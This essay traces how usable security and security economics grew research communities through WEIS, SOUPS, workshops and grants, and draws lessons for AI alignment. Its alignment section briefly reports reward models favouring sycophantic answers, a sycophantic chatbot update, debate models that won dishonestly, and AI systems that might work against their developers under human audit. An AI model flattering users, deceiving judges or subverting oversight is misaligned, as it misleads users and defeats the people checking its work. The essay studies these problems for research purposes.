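# How Usable Security Built a Human-Factors Research Community, and What AI Alignment Can Learn from It

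## What usable security is, and where human behavior enters AI alignment

Usable security is the study of how people understand and use security and privacy systems, and the design of systems that fit how people actually behave. It is a branch of computer security, but it takes many of its methods from psychology, economics and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Whitten and Tygar (1999) found very little earlier research on the subject when they wrote *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*. Over the next two decades, usable security gained its own workshops, conferences, grants and doctoral programs, and researchers trained to study people joined the engineers.

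Since 2019, some AI researchers have wanted the same for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Copying the workshops and grants used in security will help only to the extent that the originals led to new research, rather than gathering people who would have done the work anyway.

### Two studies from 1999

A mathematically sound encryption program can still fail to protect its users if they cannot work out how to encrypt. Whitten and Tygar tested this with PGP 5.0, a commercial program for protecting email. They chose it because its interface looked good by ordinary standards, and its marketing promised to make cryptography "accessible for novice computer users."

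PGP gives each user a public key to share and a private key to keep secret. Other people encrypt messages to the user with the public key, and the user decrypts them with the private key. A sender therefore needs the recipient's public key, not the sender's own.

The twelve participants were all experienced with email and had at least some college education. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign who had to send a secret itinerary to five teammates in a signed and encrypted email. They had 90 minutes and the manuals. Four succeeded, two of them only after the experimenter, posing as a teammate, emailed them fairly explicit hints. Seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their teammates could not read it. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically.

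Whitten and Tygar wanted to find severe problems and did not try to estimate a failure rate for the public, which would take far more than twelve people. Their test was also easier than everyday use in one respect, because the instructions told participants to sign and encrypt, and nobody reminds people to do that in ordinary life.

Whitten and Tygar concluded that good general interface design is not enough for security. They define security software as usable if the people expected to use it know which security tasks they must perform, can figure out how to perform them, avoid dangerous errors, and feel comfortable enough to keep using it. Security software is hard to make usable for reasons that don't apply to a word processor. Protection is a secondary goal for people who want to send email, so they put off learning about it. The rules are abstract, and the software can give little useful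 feedback because only the user knows what they wanted to protect. An attacker needs only one weak point, and a secret exposed for even a minute may be permanently compromised.

A day after the conference talk, Wheeler (1999), in *PGP User Interface work at CMU*, relayed the numbers to developers of open-source encryption tools.

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, studied passwords in the workplace. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from one technology company, and then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm. Some employees chose weak passwords or wrote them down. Adams and Sasse traced much of this behavior to the companies' rules, though security departments tended to regard these employees as careless. Companies made staff change passwords often so that a stolen one would soon stop working. Employees who had to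 invent a new password every month could not remember it, so they wrote it down or picked something easy to guess. Some used a series such as name1, name2, name3, which was even harder to remember because similar items interfere with one another in memory. One employee knew that individual passwords let the company trace who did what, and used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed.

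Half of the questionnaire's respondents reported writing their passwords down, but the other half left the question blank, so the figure is less reliable than it looks. Adams and Sasse also relied on self-reports and had no comparison group of users who weren't forced to change their passwords. Their claim that frequent changes lowered security overall is plausible, but they did not measure it directly.

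Cryptographers aren't trained in memory interference or in what people do when a rule gets in the way of their job. Ross Anderson's *Psychology and Security Resource Page* attributes many system failures to designers who picture threats and protections differently from their users. It credits the PGP study with starting research on security usability, though other sources date the start earlier. *When User Needs Meet Power* (Parkin, 2025) places the field's academic beginnings in the 1970s, and a speaker's biography in USENIX's *Reflecting on Twenty Years of Usable Privacy and Security* credits Mary Ellen Zurko with defining user-centered security in 1996.

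Neither 1999 paper came out of a program for recruiting behavioral scientists. Whitten and Tygar worked in computer science departments and drew on some background in psychology, anthropology and theater. The other study began because the technology company was spending too much on resetting forgotten passwords. Both papers also predate the field's first dedicated conference, the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security. Some usable security research would therefore have happened without the later workshops and grants, which should be credited only for what they added.

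### Human judgment as training data

Technical alignment research develops training, evaluation and oversight methods to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Plenty of behavioral research on AI falls outside it. For example, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how flattering chatbots affect their users. Such work becomes alignment research when someone uses it to change how developers train or test a model.

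In the security studies, people struggled with a finished product, whereas in alignment people's judgments also help make the product. Human feedback means people's judgments of AI outputs, which developers use to train or test a model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. Paid raters then compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each answer. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

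Raters disagree and make mistakes. Random mistakes average out over enough comparisons, but hiring more raters doesn't remove errors that lean in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions could cause such a bias if stress shifts many raters' judgment the same way.

A small example shows how a lean gets through. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind several widely used reward models. When one answer contained technical jargon and the other did not, raters chose the jargon 54.4% of the time. Suppose the answers were otherwise equally good, so that unbiased raters would have split evenly. The usual formula for turning choices into scores, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that raters choose answer A over answer B as

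$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Put 0.544 on the left, and the jargon answer comes out ahead by $\ln(0.544/0.456)$, or about 0.18. Ten times as many raters with the same taste would only pin down the 0.18 more precisely.

The developer then adjusts the language model. In its idealized form, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. A model that began by using jargon in half its answers would use it in 54% of them at $\beta = 1$ and in 85% at $\beta = 10$, although the raters' tilt toward jargon was only about four points.

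In real data, jargon may go along with expertise, so the raters may have had a good reason for some of those choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in jargon, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. The reward models' scores contradicted the human majority more than half the time. Further training on counterexamples cut that disagreement by about 17 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the comparisons influence the scores, though it doesn't prove that the original 54.4% caused the problem.

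Sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are wrong, matters more than jargon, which is fairly harmless. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the scores favored agreement and fell on the others. Their mathematical analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, and the experiment starts from finished reward models, so it does not directly observe human raters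 favoring sycophantic answers.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may reward agreement because an agreeable answer feels more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes explain much of this, developers should see less sycophancy when one person writes the question and another judges the answers. Testing this conjecture requires an experiment on raters, which psychologists know how to design but most machine learning engineers have never run.

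Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that proved sycophantic. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes may together have made the model sycophantic, so the clicks are only a suspected contributor.

All of this assumes that attentive raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but increasingly they can't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives the example of a rater who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. One proposed method gives the rater an AI assistant. In another, called debate, two strong models argue opposite sides and a person judges.

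Each remedy moves the weak point to another human behavior. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda, which draws on OpenAI's 2019 call for social scientists, asks whether raters ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it slavishly, and whether discussion among raters improves their judgments. In early debate experiments with human participants, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. AISI also expects people to audit the actions of AI systems that might be working against their developers. Auditors would have to look for rare bad actions in a long stream of harmless ones, and it is hard to stay attentive during such a task.

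Alignment is worse off than security was in one respect, because a rater who approves flawed code may never hear about the mistake. Participants in the PGP study heard about theirs when teammates wrote back to complain that they could not read the message.

### Ways to recruit behavioral scientists

A psychologist who could help with passwords or raters probably doesn't know which engineers have a suitable problem. The psychologist also needs money, some technical knowledge, and somewhere to publish that a psychology department will respect. A recruitment mechanism is an arrangement designed to remove at least one of these obstacles.

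An invitational workshop is a small meeting whose organizers choose the participants, usually without published proceedings. It should make research partners easier to find, because participants can learn who works on what over two days of talks and meals. But it adds almost nothing to a CV. A refereed venue, which is a conference or journal that publishes papers after peer review, lets work between two disciplines count toward an academic career. It needs reviewers who can judge both the experiment and the engineering, and over time it sets the standard for what passes review.

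Grant programs pay for the work, including salaries and studies on people. They can require applicants to form teams that mix disciplines, though a team formed to satisfy a funder may break up when the money runs out. Doctoral programs train one person in two disciplines, who then has much less need to find a partner. These programs are slow, and their graduates need somewhere to work.

A fellowship pays an individual to try the field for a limited time, with little commitment on either side. Direct hiring is a larger commitment that makes the behavioral scientist an employee or contractor. It doesn't depend on academic rewards, and it can provide access that outsiders lack, such as to a company's staff or to an AI developer's raters and training methods. But the scientist gives up control over publication. Whitten and Tygar expected that public research on security usability would have to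 come from researchers, because software companies are not eager to advertise flaws in their own products.

### Four levels of success

Organizers and funders often report that an arrangement "worked" but mean quite different things by it. It helps to separate four levels of success and to ask, at each one, what would have happened without the workshop, grant or program.

1. People attend. Organizers can count heads exactly, but the people who accept an invitation are mostly those with an interest already, and some would have met elsewhere. The informative number is how many came from outside the field and would otherwise have stayed there.
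2. They collaborate across disciplines. Joint papers are the usual evidence, often drawn as a co-authorship network, a map that links two researchers if they have written a paper together. Organizers tend to invite people who already work together or are about to. A dense network among the guests may reflect only a well-chosen guest list, so the comparison has to be with similar pairs whom nobody brought together.
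3. The research is good, meaning that it answers a question that matters and holds up. Strong researchers do strong work in most settings, and another funder might have paid for the same study. A psychologist who moves into alignment also leaves some other project undone.
4. Practice changes. A company drops a password rule, or an AI developer changes how it collects ratings. Companies have reasons of their own for doing such things, above all cost.

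Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, and sometimes a level is missing. The PGP study was influential research by two people from computer science. Good research can also fail to change practice. Parkin notes that organizations took decades to accept that password complexity rules were unfit for purpose, although usability researchers had the evidence early. He adds that people with the power to make a change may ignore it or adopt only the convenient parts.

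Claims about practice are also the easiest to inflate. *Human-centred security in government and commercial applications*, a case study that University College London (UCL) submitted to Britain's national research assessment, identifies the telecommunications company BT as the firm that hired Sasse for the password study. According to UCL, the resulting paper led to single sign-on (one login for many systems), less complex passwords and longer expiry periods. Adams and Sasse report that the company decided to introduce single sign-on for its most burdened users. But BT commissioned the study because forgotten passwords were already overloading its help desk at rising cost, and it might well have bought single sign-on without the study. UCL does not compare BT with a similar company that had no study.

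## The Workshop on the Economics of Information Security

BT had a good reason to fix its password rules because it was paying for the overloaded help desk. A company that could prevent a failure has much less reason to do so when the cost falls on somebody else. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, made this the central point of a 2001 paper. The following year, Anderson and the economist Hal Varian convened the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS) at Berkeley, and it has met every year since.

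### Who pays for fraud

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson argued that perverse incentives did at least as much harm as weak technology. Many security researchers at the time expected better technology, such as stronger firewalls and formal proofs of cryptographic protocols, to solve their problems. Anderson's first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less of it.

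A hypothetical example shows how the rule changes a bank's decision. Suppose criminals make 1,000 fraudulent withdrawals a year, each of $500, for a total of $500,000. The bank could stop 80% of these withdrawals by spending $200,000 a year on better security.

| Yearly cost | Bank is liable for fraud | Customers are liable for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Old security | Bank $500,000; customers $0 | Bank $0; customers $500,000 |
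| Better security | Bank $300,000; customers $0 | Bank $200,000; customers $100,000 |

Better security prevents $400,000 of fraud for $200,000, so it is worth having under either rule. But only the liable bank buys it, because the other bank would spend $200,000 to save its customers' money and none of its own. If a bank bears a share $s$ of the losses, it buys the better security when $400{,}000 \times s > 200{,}000$, which means when it bears more than half of them.

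In principle, the customers could pay the bank to improve. With a million customers, each would have to contribute 20 cents to avoid an average loss of 40 cents. Few would bother, and none could check what the bank did with the money.

In practice, though, British banks spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore later attributed this to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became lazy. Liability may therefore affect how carefully a bank works more than how much it spends. Some of the British spending may have been a response to the fraud. The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks differed in other ways, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

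Anderson found similar problems elsewhere. In a denial-of-service attack, criminals take over many people's computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. Varian had pointed out that a computer's owner might pay $100 to protect it but wouldn't pay $1 to stop criminals from using it against Amazon. A software company racing to dominate a market has to ship early and attract outside developers, and strict security makes those developers' work harder.

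Buyers also can't tell good security products from bad ones. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay $2,000 at most. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market and the price falls to $1,000. Official evaluations of security products are supposed to fix this, but a company that pays to have its own product evaluated can shop around for a lenient evaluator.

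### The first workshop

The partnership behind WEIS began well before the workshop. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls getting to know Varian by email when both served on a conference's program committee. They had dinner in May 2000, when Anderson was in California for a security conference. Anderson had been puzzling over the British banks' higher spending since at least 1994, and Varian suggested moral hazard as an explanation. Varian also gave him a book he had co-written on the economics of information, and later commented on the economic arguments in Anderson's security textbook. The 2001 paper came out of that textbook. About 17 people heard Anderson present it at a security conference that December, although an earlier talk had drawn a larger audience.

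Camp's *The State of Economics of Information Security* lists four institutions where work on the subject began independently at nearly the same time. At Harvard, Camp and the economist Catherine Wolfram had already published a proposal for a market in software vulnerabilities. Larry Gordon and Marty Loeb, business professors at the University of Maryland, had a paper on security investment under review before they heard of Anderson's. WEIS therefore did not start this research, but it may have helped these researchers find one another.

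Anderson and Varian planned the meeting while Anderson was on sabbatical at Berkeley in late 2001. They used a search engine to find isolated papers that applied economics to security, then invited their authors. They also issued an open call, which Hettinga (2002) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list under the title *Workshop on Economics and Information Security*. The organizers wanted only 30 to 35 participants and asked each applicant for a one- or two-page position paper. They welcomed people from insurance, corporate risk management and law enforcement as well as academics. Doug Tygar, co-author of the PGP study, was general chair. The program committee also included Camp, Gordon, Loeb and the security writer Bruce Schneier.

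The sessions listed in WEIS's *Workshop on Economics and Information Security* (2002) covered security metrics, investment, liability and the incentives created by technical designs. Among the workshop's papers was Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which is a good example of what an economist could add. Varian considered two parties who both benefit when a system works. Party $i$ gains $v_i$ if it works and pays $c_i$ for each unit of effort $x_i$. Suppose their efforts add up, so that the system works with probability $P(x_1 + x_2)$, and party 1 can prevent failures more cheaply. Acting alone, party 1 keeps adding effort until

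$$v_1 P'(x_1 + x_2) = c_1$$

At that point, one more unit of effort is worth to party 1 exactly what it costs. Party 1 ignores the benefit to party 2 and so stops too early. If party 1 must pay a fine of $v_2$ whenever the system fails, the condition becomes

$$(v_1 + v_2) P'(x_1 + x_2) = c_1$$

which is the best outcome for the two together. This is a general version of the argument for making banks liable.

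The answer changes when a system is only as secure as its most careless user. If party 1 must compensate party 2 for every failure, party 2 has no reason to take care, and party 1's efforts are wasted. Varian showed that a negligence rule works better here, because a party pays only if it falls short of a set standard of care. Full refunds therefore make sense for fraud that only the bank can prevent, but less sense where customers must also guard their PINs. Varian described these as standard results in the economics of liability, but an engineer who knew only that whoever can fix a problem should pay for it could easily have missed the case for a negligence rule.

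Two doctoral students also spoke. Stuart Schechter of Harvard proposed measuring a system's security by what it would cost to break in. Alessandro Acquisti, who had worked with Varian on part of his thesis, challenged Varian's 1996 proposal for a market in personal information that could leave everyone better off. Acquisti argued that such a market could fail, partly because people give too little weight to future harm from disclosing their data.

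### Peer review without published proceedings

Attendance doubled in 2003 and had passed 100 by 2012. Anderson partly credits the early growth to a public fight over Trusted Computing, a plan by Microsoft, Intel and others to add a security chip to personal computers. He saw the plan as a way to lock customers in to Microsoft's products. The publicity may have attracted people who cared more about Microsoft than about economics, and the totals don't show how many participants were economists.

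WEIS also became more selective about papers. It began with position papers in 2002, but its *Call for Papers* (2026) specifies double-blind review. WEIS still publishes no refereed proceedings. Authors may format a paper however their field prefers and can later submit a revised version to a special issue of the *Journal of Cybersecurity* or elsewhere.

This arrangement suits economists, who need journal articles to build their careers. A journal may reject work that has already appeared in a conference's proceedings, but economists can get comments from security experts at WEIS and still publish in an economics journal. The arrangement probably suits computer scientists less well, since they build their careers on conference papers and a WEIS paper counts for less in their field than one at a major refereed conference.

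### What economists gained

Economists found unusual questions in security, and the data to study them. At the 2004 workshop, Varian, Fredrik Wallenberg and Glenn Woroch presented an analysis of the US do-not-call list, which lets people block telephone sales calls. They used a freedom of information request to get data on more than 60 million sign-ups. *Economics of Information Security*, an introduction to that year's papers, explains that highly educated people with mortgages were more likely to sign up. The data could not show whether they received more calls or valued their time more.

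Another question was why people say they care about privacy and then give their data away. Acquisti and Jens Grossklags studied this with tools from consumer psychology, and the question became a research subject of its own. By 2007 the workshop had more behavioral work than its program had room for, and Acquisti, Anderson and Schneier decided to start a separate workshop on security and human behavior, which first met in 2008.

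In a paper for the 2006 workshop, Benjamin Edelman, then an economics doctoral student at Harvard, tested something close to Anderson's worry about lenient evaluators. He examined seals that websites could obtain to show that they respected privacy. Edelman found, according to Anderson's *Economics and Security Resource Page*, that sites with the TRUSTe seal were much more likely to be malicious than sites without it. Dishonest sites have more to gain from looking trustworthy, so a certifier that doesn't check carefully will attract them.

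The evidence that economics journals rewarded this work is weaker. In 2009 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which economists read widely, published a survey of online crime by Tyler Moore, Richard Clayton and Anderson, but all three were computer scientists.

### Research and policy after 2002

The clearest case of the workshop prompting new research began with a disagreement in 2004 about whether researchers should publish the security flaws they find. Anderson's 2001 paper had supplied some of the background. Suppose a program has a million bugs and testers find one for every thousand hours of work. An attacker who works 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, which is only 1% of the total, and so will probably miss the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but that doesn't fit its own assumptions. The argument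 survives the correction.)

Eric Rescorla argued at the workshop that fixing one more bug in a program with many bugs hardly helps, while publishing the bug makes attacks easier. Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang replied that software companies won't fix anything without the threat of publication. Which side was right depended partly on how many bugs real programs contain. Andy Ozment, a new student of Anderson's, collected bug reports and concluded at the next workshop that software does get more secure with age. He later published on the question with Schechter, who had spoken at the first WEIS. The workshop plausibly sped up this work, though Anderson had been studying software reliability since 1999 and might have given a student the same project anyway.

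Vulnerability markets are a weaker case. Camp and Wolfram had proposed that companies trade credits for insecure software, much as they trade pollution permits. In the market that actually developed, security companies paid hackers for information about flaws. Two startups were already doing this by 2002, too early for the first workshop to have had much influence. Camp's analysis was still useful because it identified a bad incentive in the new market. A company that buys a flaw to protect its subscribers gains if the flaw leaks, because non-subscribers are left exposed and a subscription looks more valuable.

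Policymakers came to the community for estimates. In 2011 the security company Detica claimed in a marketing brochure that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, and the Cabinet Office endorsed the figure. It was widely derided, and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser asked Anderson's group for a more defensible one. Anderson, Clayton and Moore recruited five other researchers, including an expert on white-collar crime, and presented the results at WEIS in 2012.

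"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" found that the indirect costs of online crime were far larger than what the criminals earned. One network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its operators about $3.5 million. Fighting spam cost roughly $1 billion worldwide, so the network's share of that cost was about $330 million, or nearly $100 for every dollar its operators made. The paper concluded that governments should put more effort into arresting the few gangs responsible. The British government had given the police only £20 million of an extra £650 million for cybersecurity over four years.

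In a 2008 report for the European Union's network security agency, Anderson and three colleagues recommended a law requiring companies to disclose security breaches. The European Commission later included such a requirement in its draft data protection regulation, but most American states already had similar laws, so the Commission could have taken the idea from them instead. Sasha Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti studied the American laws and found no convincing evidence that disclosure reduced identity theft.

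### How many economists joined

Anderson learned much of his economics from Varian's books, and a skeptic could say that security researchers borrowed economists' ideas without recruiting many economists. The list of organizers gives this some support. Of the 23 people WEIS lists as chairs or co-chairs of its first 17 workshops, only about four were economists by profession (Varian, Gert Wagner, Nicola Jentzsch and Dan Houser), and perhaps half a dozen others came from business or public policy schools. But chairs are often just the local hosts, so this is a crude measure of who wrote the papers.

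A co-authorship network would be more informative. *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines* (Chen and Yan, 2025) maps collaboration at two other security conferences but does not include WEIS. *Building a Scientific Community* (Souza, Geuna and Lawson, 2025) studies the economics of science, which also has its own workshop, by finding authors who cited two founding papers and analyzing the links among them. It concludes that after three decades the field was still becoming independent and cohesive. The same method could be applied to WEIS, starting with the authors who cite Anderson's 2001 paper and Gordon and Loeb's early work on investment.

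Well-known economists still speak at WEIS. George Loewenstein gave a keynote in 2007, and WEIS's *Program* (2026) lists a lecture by Susan Athey of Stanford on the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks. A keynote is weak evidence of recruitment, since the speaker may never work on security again.

Acquisti's career is a better reply to the skeptic. He learned economics and security together as a student, spoke at the first workshop, co-chaired the sixth, and was still chairing a session and presenting research on privacy in 2026. A field may need only a few established economists if they help train people like him. However, Varian influenced Acquisti before WEIS existed, so what the workshop gave him was an audience and, later, colleagues. Borrowing from economics also went unusually well because an engineer can learn moral hazard from a textbook and apply it the same week, while learning to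 run a sound experiment on human judgment takes much longer.

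## The Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security

Usable security, which depends on experiments with people, got its own refereed venue in July 2005, when Carnegie Mellon University hosted the first Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS). Three smaller meetings over the previous nine years had led up to it. SOUPS had a refereed papers track from its first year, whereas WEIS leaves publication to the journals.

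### Three small meetings

The first was the New Security Paradigms Workshop of 1996, where Zurko and Simon's *User-Centered Security* gave a name to security systems that have usability as a primary goal. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had already listed "psychological acceptability" among eight principles for protecting computers. Some of the other principles became standard, but Zurko and Simon could find only two published studies since 1985 that had applied usability methods to secure systems. One logged users' errors and found that the pattern didn't change with experience. In the other, a team set a usability target for a security application and met it by testing mock-ups and revising the design. Zurko and Simon took this as a sign that secure software responds to usability methods as well as other software does, though two studies are limited evidence for such a general claim.

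They attributed part of the neglect to the military, where much of computer security began. Soldiers follow even onerous procedures, so designers had little reason to make the procedures easy. Unix, for example, let users choose who could read their new files, but the choice applied to a whole working session. Someone who moved from public to private work had to remember to change the setting, and would probably forget. Two other systems, Multics and VMS, attached the setting to the folder, so a new file in a private folder started out private. That design gives the user less to remember and is also more secure.

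In 1996, Zurko and Simon also wrote that casual users would probably fail to manage their PGP keys safely. They based this on the program's design, and nobody had yet watched people try to use it. Whitten and Tygar confirmed the prediction for a later version in 1999.

Another seven years passed before researchers in the area held their first formal gathering, according to Wehby's *Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS 2005)*. It was a workshop in April 2003 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. CHI 2003's *Workshop on Human-Computer Interaction and Security Systems* (2003) lists 14 papers, including work by Sasse, Whitten, Tygar, Zurko and Lorrie Cranor, who was then a researcher at AT&T. The organizers admitted one author per paper and told everyone to read all the papers beforehand. Each talk lasted five minutes, with at most five more for questions, and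 the organizers counted dinner as part of the workshop.

The participants' notes, *HCI & Security Systems Workshop Summary*, frankly describe what divided the two groups. Engineers used "transparency" to mean hiding the security machinery, while users took it to mean making the machinery visible. Security researchers liked mathematical proofs, and this subject had none. Their research goals often conflicted with those of the interface researchers, and the notes recommend saying so openly. The suggested follow-ups were a panel at CHI, a workshop or panel at a security conference, and a special issue of a journal or magazine, but nobody seems to have proposed a new conference.

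That idea came out of a larger workshop that Cranor chaired in July 2004 at DIMACS, a research center at Rutgers University. According to *DIMACS Workshop on Usable Privacy and Security Software* (Casals, 2004), anyone could register without submitting a paper, and an invited group stayed for a third day to identify research problems. Nine of the 28 scheduled speakers had organized the CHI workshop or written for it, so the organizers built on an existing group but added many people to it.

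Two of the talks show why security researchers had something to gain (abstracts in DIMACS, 2004). Roger Dingledine spoke about systems for sending messages anonymously. Two people can encrypt their email without anyone else's help, but an anonymous sender has to hide among other users. If an observer knows only that a message came from someone on the system, the chance of guessing the sender is one in ten with ten equally likely senders, and one in 10,000 with 10,000. Long delays make messages harder to trace, but they also drive users away. Dingledine therefore suggested that a faster system with weaker technical protection could be safer, because more people would use it.

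Fabian Monrose described how people choose their own graphical passwords, which consist of images or points on an image. Their choices were far more predictable than the number of possible passwords implied, and in some cases correlated with the user's race or gender. The effect was strong enough to make one scheme insecure.

According to Wehby, participants at Rutgers wanted an event that combined refereed papers with less formal discussion. Neither workshop had given researchers a publication that would count for much in hiring or promotion, so they needed the refereed papers. They also needed the discussion, because people who couldn't agree on the meaning of "transparency" had to talk a great deal before they could judge one another's papers.

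### The first symposium

Cranor, who had by then moved to Carnegie Mellon, chaired the new symposium there, and Zurko was in charge of the refereed papers. Years later Cranor told O'Gara (2019), a trade journalist, that little had been known about how to make privacy and security tools usable. Arshad and Reeder (2005), in *Report on Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS)*, describe participants from universities and industry with backgrounds in computer security, privacy, human-computer interaction, cognitive science and public policy. They don't say how many came from each.

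The program included tutorials for people who knew either security or interface design but not both. In one, Simson Garfinkel taught the basics of security and privacy to people who weren't security experts. In another, Jason Hong taught interface design, from paper mock-ups to tests in which participants say aloud what they are thinking. The symposium also had ten refereed papers, along with posters, panels and discussion sessions. One panel and one discussion session addressed whether researchers should test security by attacking the participants in their own studies, a problem peculiar to this field.

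The first paper came from Susan Wiedenbeck and colleagues, who had built a system that lets users log in by clicking a sequence of points in a photograph. Users can't reliably click the same pixel twice, so the system accepts any click within a small box around each point. Wiedenbeck's team found that people remembered their points better when the box was larger, while the choice of photograph made no significant difference. These results favor a larger box for usability, but a designer also has to consider security. Doubling the box's width and height leaves only a quarter as many distinct places to click, which cuts the number of possible five-click passwords by a factor of $4^5$, or 1,024.

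The keynote speaker, the firewall expert Bill Cheswick, was less hopeful about users. Cheswick had cleaned the adware and spyware off his father's Windows computer, but it was infected again within weeks. His father didn't want any security fix that might break the machine, since he was getting his work done. Cheswick concluded that it was futile to rely on home users to keep their computers secure, and wanted manufacturers to ship computers with unneeded features switched off. Engineers can solve some behavioral problems in security this way, by removing the decision from the user.

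SOUPS probably didn't prompt much new research in its first year. CERIAS's *CFP* (2005), a call for papers that a security center at Purdue University posted on January 21, gave a deadline of February 25. Five weeks is hardly enough to design a study on people, run it and write it up. MyHuiban, a website that compiles conference statistics, lists 39 submissions, and even if some authors heard earlier, most were probably sending in work they had already begun. In later years researchers could plan a study with SOUPS in mind, so the venue had a better chance of affecting what they did.

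### Growth at SOUPS and elsewhere

SOUPS became an independent body in 2016 and partnered with USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, for hosting and administration. Since 2018 it has usually met alongside the USENIX Security Symposium, where Whitten and Tygar had presented the PGP study. The program committee accepted 30 of 157 submissions (19%) in 2025 (SOUPS, 2025). The 2026 symposium met in Germany, partly to help people who have difficulty traveling to the United States, and the organizers plan to rejoin USENIX Security in 2027.

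The fourfold increase in submissions since 2005 is good evidence of a healthy conference, but the whole subject was growing. In *Human Factors in Security Research*, Kaur, van Eeten and colleagues reviewed the proceedings of 14 conferences from 2008 to 2018 and found 557 papers that directly studied people. The yearly number of these papers rose from 21 to 88, and their share of all papers rose from 3.4% to 6.1%. Of the 557, SOUPS published 198 and CHI published 133. ACM CCS, a large general security conference, published none in 2008 and nine in 2018.

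One explanation is that SOUPS trained authors and reviewers who then took the subject to bigger conferences. Another is that smartphones and social networks gave ordinary people many more security decisions to make, and researchers followed. Both are probably true to some extent. The publication counts don't show how much each contributed, because nobody knows how many of the 198 papers would have appeared at CHI or elsewhere without SOUPS. But the field didn't depend on SOUPS for publication, since almost two-thirds of the papers appeared somewhere else.

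### Who writes with whom

Chen and Yan mapped the co-authorship network of SOUPS from 2005 to 2023, which covers 402 papers and 1,069 authors. They compared it with the network of Financial Cryptography and Data Security (FC), a conference founded in 1997 that had published 651 papers by 1,373 authors up to 2023. At SOUPS, the largest group of authors connected through chains of joint papers contained 553 people, or about 52% of all authors, compared with 42% at FC.

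| Papers up to | SOUPS authors | Share in the largest group | Longest chain, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 45 | 22% | 2 |
| 2010 | 217 | 24% | 7 |
| 2016 | 477 | 39% | 7 |
| 2022 | 969 | 46% | 9 |
| 2023 | 1,069 | 52% | 15 |

The community has become more connected, but the exact percentages are sensitive to single joint papers that link separate groups. In 2023 the largest group gained 110 members although only 100 new authors joined the network, so it must have absorbed people from other groups. The longest chain grew from nine steps to 15 at the same time, apparently because a separate cluster became attached at the group's edge.

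Team size also explains part of the difference from FC. A paper with $n$ authors creates $n(n-1)/2$ links, so four authors produce six links and three authors produce three. SOUPS papers averaged 4.24 authors and FC papers averaged 3.05. By 2023, 79% of SOUPS papers had at least four authors. Larger teams will connect more people even if researchers in the two fields are equally willing to work with strangers.

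A few authors connect much of the SOUPS network. Cranor had written SOUPS papers with 73 different people and Acquisti with 50, while the most common number of collaborators was four. At FC, the two most connected authors had 43 and 25. Most SOUPS authors were much less involved. SOUPS authors averaged 1.6 papers each, so at least 40% of them published there only once. Chen and Yan consider the well-connected authors crucial to the wider network, but they did not recalculate the network without those authors, so it is unclear how much it would fragment. A high count also doesn't prove that someone brought people in from other fields, because a professor who publishes with one student after another will accumulate collaborators too. Both Cranor and Acquisti taught at Carnegie Mellon, which set up a doctoral program in the subject.

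A more basic problem with using this network to judge SOUPS as a recruitment mechanism is that it doesn't show whether SOUPS led to a collaboration. Co-authors finished their SOUPS paper before they arrived at that year's symposium. Some may have met at an earlier one, or teamed up because SOUPS gave them somewhere to publish, but others would have written the same paper for CHI.

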